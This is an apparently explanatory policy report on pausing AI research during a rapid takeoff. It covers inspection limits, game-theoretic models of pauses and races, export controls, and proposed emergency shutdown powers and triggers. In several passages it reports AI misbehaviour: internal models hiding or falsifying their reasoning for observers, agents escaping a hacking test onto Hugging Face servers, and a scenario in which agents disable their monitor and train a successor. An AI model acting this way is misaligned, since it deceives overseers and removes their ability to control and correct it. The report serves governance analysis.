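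The inspector also could not rely on the agents' own account of their work. Researchers have often monitored models by reading the reasoning they write out before acting, but Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide this reasoning or write a misleading version for observers.

A fairly small gap in the inspection could let a takeoff continue. Gan assumes that quadrupling the computing power used for research only doubles its pace, so a company that uses a quarter of the computing power still works at half the pace. In the model, a company that puts 0.85 per cent of its computing power into capability research still completes the takeoff in 47 months. At 5 per cent, the same equations give 33 months. An inspector who could account for 95 per cent of a company's chips might therefore delay a takeoff by little more than a year, if the number of hidden chips grew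 along with the rest.

Switching off whole data centres would be much easier to check than halting only the research, because an idle data centre uses little electricity. But it would also cut off hospitals, banks and everyone else who uses the company's models. Officials would therefore be tempted to halt only the research, and would then have to tell it apart from customers' work.

### What happens to a pause when computing power keeps growing

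If a government stops research but lets companies keep buying chips, research will restart with more computing power than it had when it stopped. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. The table shows how this affects a pause that begins on the first day of an 18-month takeoff. The middle column assumes that research then restarts at full speed. The last column shows how long a rival that started six months behind would need to catch up if it secretly broke the pause at that point.

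| Months since the pause began | Length of the takeoff after a restart | Rival's catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 months | 12 months |
| 6 | 14.4 months | 10.3 months |
| 12 | 11.2 months | 8.6 months |
| 18 | 8.6 months | 7.1 months |
| 24 | 6.5 months | 5.7 months |

A one-year pause delays the end of the takeoff by only about five months, because the takeoff goes faster afterwards. After a three-year pause, the takeoff would last less than four months. A government might be well prepared for such a fast takeoff if it had used the pause to pass laws or improve safety, but if it had merely waited, it would have much less time to respond to the next incident than it had to the first.

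Gan's main interest is in a pause that two rival powers agree on. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means picking up methods developed by the leader. In a simplified version of the model, the follower's own research closes a fixed amount of the gap, *a*, each month, and diffusion closes a fixed fraction, δ, of whatever gap remains. If the leader stops when the gap is *G*, the follower catches up after

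ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*) ÷ δ months.

Diffusion slows as the gap closes because the follower has less left to copy, so a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. During a long pause the gap stays the same, but the follower accumulates chips, so a secret programme would catch up sooner.

Whether either country would cheat depends on the chance of being caught in time. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1 if both race. If a cheat is caught, both countries race. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches 32 per cent, since 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors must do more to keep that chance at 32 per cent, which costs more. The most either country would pay for inspection is 1.5, the difference between pausing and racing. In Gan's example, the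 cost reaches that limit almost 19 months into the pause, when the catch-up time has fallen to 6.9 months.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspection costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspection costs twice as much | Never holds |
| A country needs two months to restart its research | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
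| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never holds |

Nearly all the inputs are assumptions, so the dates in the table are not forecasts. The 18-month takeoff, the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project. Gan chose the payoffs, the cost of inspection and the growth of computing power, and picked the rate of diffusion to produce the 12-month catch-up time. Gan also writes that there is no evidence on how much each country values survival and control of AI. The general result is more reliable. If chips accumulate during a pause, each side has less and less time to respond to cheating. This hardly depends on the length of the takeoff, since extending it from 18 to 36 months moves the last safe month only from 18.9 to 19.1.

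The model also gives a better reason to restrict data centres than Hochul's order suggests. Halting construction cannot stop research already under way, but if research were halted too, chips would accumulate more slowly, so the pause could last longer and the takeoff after it would be less sudden.

### Why a worse disaster might not slow the race

An agreement assumes that both sides want to stop. In the race that *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models, a warning shot would not make them want to, because a disaster would harm both equally. Two players compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. The player that deploys first, the leader, pays a development cost *I*. With probability π the system stays under control and is worth *V*, of which the follower gets a share *S*. Otherwise there is a global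 disaster that costs each player *D*. The expected payoffs are

leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*.

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)*D*, is the same for both players, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever *V* is greater than *I* ÷ ((1 − 2*S*)π), however large *D* is.

Suppose that AGI is worth 100, costs 10 to develop and has a 60 per cent chance of staying under control, that the winner takes everything, and that each player would lose 500 in a disaster. The leader expects to lose 150 and the follower expects to lose 200. Both would be better off if nobody deployed the system, but each would rather lead than follow. If a warning shot convinces them that they would each lose 5,000 in a disaster, the expected losses rise to 1,950 and 2,000, and leading is still better by 50.

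Under nuclear deterrence, according to the paper, a country that does not attack can expect to survive, so the destruction a war would cause is a reason not to attack. In the AGI model, a player that waits suffers the disaster anyway because its rival goes ahead.

This result depends on the assumption that waiting cannot prevent the disaster. If it could, a player that held back in the example would expect to lose nothing instead of 200, and the size of the disaster would matter a great deal. *Strategic Preemption* discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND in which both sides choose before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the expected cost of disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. The two models give different results for warning shots largely because only one starts with the rival already racing.

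A warning shot could also change the players' estimate of π, the chance of keeping the system under control. In the example, neither player would want to lead if that chance fell below 10 per cent, because the expected prize would no longer cover the development cost. Companies that have already spent most of that money would stop only after an extremely discouraging accident.

The result also holds only if the winner takes nearly everything. In the example, following would be slightly better than leading if the follower received 45 per cent of the prize. The paper therefore suggests a treaty to share the gains from AGI.

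Liability breaks the cancellation because only the leader would pay it. In the example, a penalty of more than 125 for causing a disaster would make following better than leading. The penalty would have to be twice *D* to make the leader as cautious as society would want. No company or government could afford that, and nobody could collect it after human extinction, so the paper proposes that developers deposit money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy a system without an independent safety certificate. A smaller deposit would still discourage some reckless launches.

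Enforcement can do more than liability when the competitors are companies in the same country. A government that stops all of them at once removes each company's fear that the others will carry on. No authority can do the same for two rival countries, so the paper's argument is stronger in that case. Inspection would help while both countries were far from AGI, because each could see that it had time to be careful. Once they were close, the country that was behind might instead learn from inspection that it was about to lose, and respond by deploying an unsafe system first.

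### The China objection

Many American politicians oppose a halt because China might not join it, and the record of arms control gives them some support. In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2026) judges that, on most of eight dimensions, conditions for cooperation are worse for AI than they were for past agreements on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. This judgement is qualitative, but it is consistent with how hard it is to inspect research that looks like ordinary business.

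The usual reply is that a few companies control most of what a rival would need. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, largely to American designs, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the chips' finest features. The United States and its allies could therefore stop their own research and restrict China's supply of new chips at the same time.

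This reply is correct but incomplete. Export controls don't remove the chips that a rival already has, and a follower that learns mostly from the leader needs fewer of its own. In Gan's model, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds only 1.3 months to its 12-month catch-up time, while halving diffusion adds 2.9 months. Preventing the theft of algorithms might therefore gain more time than restricting chips, although the model doesn't show which would be easier.

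Diffusion also weakens the China objection, because if China's progress depends largely on American discoveries, an American halt would slow China too. In Gan's example, diffusion provides 81 per cent of the follower's progress at first, and the follower's own research goes only 13 per cent as fast as the leader's would at full speed at the same level of ability. If the leader stopped alone for three years, the follower would overtake it after one year. The leader would still finish the takeoff first, in month 39.6, because it would restart with three more years' worth of chips. But the follower could use its temporary lead to attack. And if the follower had as much computing power as the leader and copied nothing, it would catch up in 4.4 months.

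A late or partial restriction may be worse than none if a rival keeps racing. Gan starts from an assumed 75 per cent chance that an unrestrained takeoff by a single country ends in catastrophe. With a rival racing too, the risk is 80 per cent. If the leader pauses everything except its safety research for the first 12 months, the risk falls to 29 per cent. But a rule that slows the leader just enough to keep its own monthly risk below a ceiling raises the total risk to 97 per cent, because the slowdown comes late and the follower catches up while both countries have very dangerous systems. The percentages are illustrative, but a backlash in the middle of a takeoff could easily produce such a rule.

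### What a halt cannot undo

Even a halt that every country obeyed would leave existing knowledge in place. Researchers who have found a more efficient way to train a model will remember it, and many such methods are already in published papers. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips needed to build a dangerous system. If a treaty exempted small clusters from inspection, its size limit would become too high as algorithms improved.

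If someone had stolen the weights of an unreleased model, closing the laboratory that built it would not stop the thief from using the model for research.

Chips are easier to control because they are physical objects, and the most powerful clusters are large and use a lot of electricity. Inspectors can seal them, utilities can cut off their power, and governments can buy or destroy them. But companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on their chips and would fight hard to keep them. Companies that kept their chips in storage could resume the takeoff soon after the halt ended.

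## Powers and triggers prepared in advance

If a legislature has already given an official the power to halt AI research when an incident occurs, the response doesn't have to wait for a law to be drafted, passed and brought into force. It still takes time to detect and disclose the incident, for the official to decide what to do, and for the company to comply.

Lutnick had to stretch export law to act against Anthropic in June. American politicians have since proposed several powers designed for AI. None of the four powers in the table was law as of early December 2026.

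| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | California's recommendations | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | One of four listed incidents | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | An emergency | "Serious and immediate danger" |
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce | The state | The federal government |
| Courts | Review afterwards, while the order stays in force | Almost no review for up to 45 days | Left to legislation | Sponsors promise "due process" |
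| Internal research | Doubtful | Covered | Covered by a cap on recursive self-improvement | Depends on the bill's text |
| Status | Introduced 23 July | Introduced 23 July, since revised | Published 18 November | Outline published 19 November |

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to stop running a model, cut off some or all of its users, or shut it down. The Secretary would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would first have to determine that one of these incidents had occurred:

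- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions or getting hold of its own weights.

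Only the second requires harm, so the Secretary could act on an escape that had hurt nobody, which officials relying on California's current reporting rules could not do.

The bill applies to companies that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year, and to systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. CISA would have 90 days after enactment to update these definitions and write rules requiring companies to maintain a working off switch. A company that broke those rules, or took more than 15 days to report an incident, could be fined up to $2 million a day. The maximum fine for disobeying a shutdown order is $20 million a day, or about $7.3 billion a year, which a company might decide to pay if it believed it was months from superintelligence.

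The list excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", in which researchers deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour. The draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack on its servers, so it was probably not written with that attack in mind. OpenAI's agents broke into the servers during a test of their hacking skills, and OpenAI could have argued that the exclusion applied. Officials could have answered that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. This would have been the stronger argument, but making it might have delayed the officials by days.

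It is also doubtful that the bill covers internal research. It applies only to companies that make "such technology" available to others. A developer with a popular chatbot could say that its unreleased models are a different technology, and a laboratory that sold nothing would not be covered at all. If an order did cover an unreleased model, it could stop automated researchers based on that model, because they cannot work unless it is running. But the company could give their work to another model, and the actions listed in the bill do not include halting training.

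### The emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would allow the Secretary of Commerce to suspend the "development, deployment, or internal use" of a model, though the Act would not halt any research by itself. A suspension order would bind the company as soon as the company received it. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, the order would also cover any later model trained largely on the suspended model's outputs, so the company could not evade it by using the model to train a successor.

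The Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement, without warning if the danger left no time to give it. This order would last at most 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and it could be renewed only with a new finding. Anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years, which executives would find harder to treat as a business expense than a fine.

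The trigger is the weak point. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape from human control. The list does not include recursive self-improvement, so to halt a takeoff, the Secretary would have to explain how that particular research might soon lead to one of those events, perhaps before anything had gone wrong.

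Outside experts might supply the explanation. Under the bill described in Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the largest developers would have to hire licensed verifiers with access to their records. A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary. A revised version of the bill would also penalise near misses and require reports of deception by models, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*.

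### California's recommendations and the SAFE AI Act

California's government published recommendations on 18 November that would let the state order an immediate shutdown of AI models in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Under the same recommendations, companies would have to develop verified procedures for shutting their models down. The state would set minimum standards itself, and independent testers would check models during training as well as before release.

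The state would also gain the power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement. Of the four proposals, only this one names the process behind an intelligence explosion. The announcement describes recursive self-improvement as a model designing its own successor "without human input". If legislators copied that phrase into a statute, a company might stay within the law by having one employee approve each new design. A useful cap would have to limit the share of the work that AI does, so somebody would have to measure that share.

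OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in San Francisco, so California has more influence over them than most states do, though they can rent computers elsewhere. The governor-elect intends to work with the legislature on the recommendations starting in January.

The SAFE AI Act is at an earlier stage. Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, published an outline on 19 November and are still taking advice on the text. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) proposes civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models", and would let states adopt stricter rules. "Stopping" a model could mean withdrawing it from customers or ending all work on it. Only ending all work would help in a takeoff, so the usefulness of the emergency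 authority depends heavily on a definition that the sponsors have yet to publish.

### Discretion or an automatic trigger

All four proposals leave the decision to somebody's judgement. A legislature could instead write a measurable threshold into the law. For example, once AI systems did 90 per cent of a company's research without people, the company would have to stop until inspectors had examined the work. The halt would apply even if officials were afraid to order it or thought the danger was a hoax.

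AI companies have already written thresholds of this kind into their safety frameworks. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines a "Critical" level for AI self-improvement. A model reaches it if it is equivalent to a superhuman research scientist, or if, for several months, it produces new generations of models in a fifth of the time they took in 2024. The framework then requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. At the lower "High" level, where a model is as useful as giving every researcher a capable mid-career assistant, the framework requires stronger security but no halt.

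Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework includes a threshold for AI that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a similar cost. If a model reached that threshold, the company would have to protect its weights more strictly and review the case for its safety before using it widely inside the company. Anthropic narrowed its promise to pause in February 2026, partly because a company that stopped alone might leave the lead to less careful rivals.

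These thresholds have two defects as legal triggers. First, waiting for several months of very fast progress would use up much of a six-month takeoff, although OpenAI's other test might be met sooner. Second, a company can rewrite its own framework. California already requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and the FRONTIER Act would do the same nationally, but that bill would let a company make a major change and wait up to 30 days to publish its justification.

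Officials would also need data that only the companies have. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would let federal evaluators ask developers how much AI development their systems complete without human review. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes confidential reports every quarter and after any material change. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes OpenAI's plan for federal regulation, in which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would measure recursive self-improvement.

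The share of work that AI does is hard to regulate because small reporting errors matter most when the share is high. The tasks left to people limit how fast a company can work. If a company reports that AI does 50 per cent of its work and the true share is 55, it is working 2.2 times as fast as it would without AI, instead of twice as fast. If it reports 90 per cent and the true share is 95, it is working 20 times as fast instead of ten.

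The threshold must also leave time to act. If research sped up at the rate that the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* estimates for coding, a tenfold speedup would become twentyfold in roughly four to five and a half months. A company that crossed the tenfold threshold just after filing a quarterly report might not tell officials for three of those months. ARI's second requirement, a report after any material change, would avoid that delay if the law counted crossing the threshold as a material change.

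A legislature could combine the two approaches by making the halt automatic and letting an official lift it. Research would then stay halted until the official acted, rather than continuing until then as it does under an ordinary emergency power. The AI Kill Switch Act applies this idea on a small scale. If a company asks the Secretary to reconsider an order and gets no answer within five days, the request fails.

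### The same incident with and without a standing power

Suppose an AI company's research agents disable the program that monitors them and start training a successor without permission. The company notices after nine days, the time OpenAI took to connect its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. It tells the government 15 days later, the longest delay the AI Kill Switch Act would allow.

Without a standing power, we assume that Congress passes a law 14 months after the incident, the median for the American disaster statutes, and that the law takes effect at once. With a standing power, we assume that a quick official signs an order three days after the incident is reported, as the FAA did after the second 737 MAX crash, and that a slow official takes five weeks, as the Interior Department did over deepwater drilling. For the last column, we assume a law that requires the company to stop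 as soon as it notices such an incident.

| Stage | No standing power | Quick official | Slow official | Automatic halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company notices | Day 9 | Day 9 | Day 9 | Day 9 |
| Government learns | Day 24 | Day 24 | Day 24 | Day 24 |
| Duty to stop begins | Day 425 | Day 27 | Day 59 | Day 9 |
| Research stops | Day 426 | Day 28 | Day 60 | Day 10 |

If the incident were equally likely at any point in a six-month takeoff, the restriction would have no chance of arriving in time without a standing power. The chance would be about 67 per cent with the slow official, 85 per cent with the quick one and 95 per cent with the automatic halt.

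With the quick official, 24 of the 28 days pass before the government learns of the incident. Reporting deadlines therefore matter much more once the government has the power to act. California shortens its deadline to 24 hours when there is an imminent threat to the public, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. A 24-hour deadline would cut the total from 28 days to 14. If the company took 54 days to notice the incident, as OpenAI may have in the Medicare case, the quick official's order would stop the research on day 73 under the 15-day deadline. In a letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other groups complained that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models.

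The automatic halt is fastest because it takes effect without government action, but for two weeks it depends entirely on the company to stop its own research. A company willing to hide the incident could also ignore the duty to halt.

An emergency order could also stay in force until the legislature acted, as Germany's reactor moratorium nearly did. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order issued on day 27 would lapse on day 72. A final order and three renewals would extend the halt to day 432, a week after the new law in the first column. Each time, the Secretary would have to show that the danger would return if the research resumed, so the halt's success would not count as proof that it was no longer needed.

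### Objections to emergency powers

Bureau of AI points out that California's "emergency" and the SAFE AI Act's "serious and immediate danger" are standards that officials would have to interpret under pressure. The AI Kill Switch Act's triggers, which include concealment from a monitoring mechanism, are more specific but not much narrower. Mills's sources said that advanced internal models sometimes write misleading reasoning for observers, which sounds like such concealment. If it is, and if the bill covers those models, that trigger may already have been met. Some vagueness is useful because nobody can list every way AI might go wrong. Requiring written reasons and an order proportionate to the danger, as the Kill Switch bill does, is a better remedy than trying to remove all the vagueness.

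False alarms could be common even with a good test. If inspectors checked five companies every month and wrongly raised the alarm in 2 per cent of checks, they would cause 1.2 false alarms a year. If real emergencies came once a decade, there would be 12 false alarms for each one, and officials might start to ignore them. The harm from a false alarm depends on what the order stops. Shutting down a public model can disrupt hospitals and banks, and the Kill Switch bill would require CISA to consider slowing the model, reducing its computing power or switching to an older version first. A pause in internal research mostly harms the company, so officials can order one on weaker evidence.

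An administration could use an emergency power against a company it disliked, and Anthropic's experience in 2026 makes this fear realistic. The FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary of Commerce to notify Congress within three days, publish final orders and prove the case at a hearing if the company asked for one. It would also prohibit federal officials from using any other law to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That might have made an order like Lutnick's unenforceable, but an official could still claim a different ground. And if the Secretary refused to act, no other federal official could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

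Both House bills let the government halt a company before any court hearing. Under the Kill Switch bill, the company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and 60 days to go to the federal appeals court in Washington, but neither step suspends the order. Under the FRONTIER Act, courts could hear only constitutional claims until the Secretary issued a final order. ARI would instead require the government to get a court's permission before halting development or internal use. This protects companies better, and judges can act within hours if necessary. But an unprepared judge would have to settle a technical dispute overnight, with the company holding most of the evidence. The argument for acting first is that a government can compensate a company for a mistaken halt, as Germany compensated its utilities, but may be unable to reverse a completed takeoff. This argument justifies a few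 days without a judge more easily than it justifies 45 days.

Nobody knows how well a halt to research would work in practice. The June order tested only how quickly Anthropic could cut off its customers. Bureau of AI recommends that companies write down who can disable each important system, how long that takes and what else would fail, and then rehearse the shutdown. California's verified shutdown procedures could include such drills. The Kill Switch bill would require companies to have an off switch but would not require them to practise using it, and its standards for how to shut a model down would be voluntary.

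The last difficulty is getting any of these powers enacted. The time this takes adds to the response lag, as before, unless the legislature finishes before the incident. Lieu said in August that Congress had to pass the Kill Switch bill in 2026 (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). The Senate's main negotiators were working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Semafor reported that the Senate draft was the only bill with a realistic chance before 2027. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* warns that seemingly minor disputes over definitions have often held up legislation. Such disputes could also delay an emergency power, which consists largely of definitions.

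If California's legislature began in January 2027 and moved as fast as it did with SB 53, a shutdown power would take effect in January 2028. A federal bill introduced in January 2027 that took 14 months to pass would become law in March 2028, the date by which OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher. Neither law would be in force by mid-2027, the earliest of the projected start dates for a takeoff.
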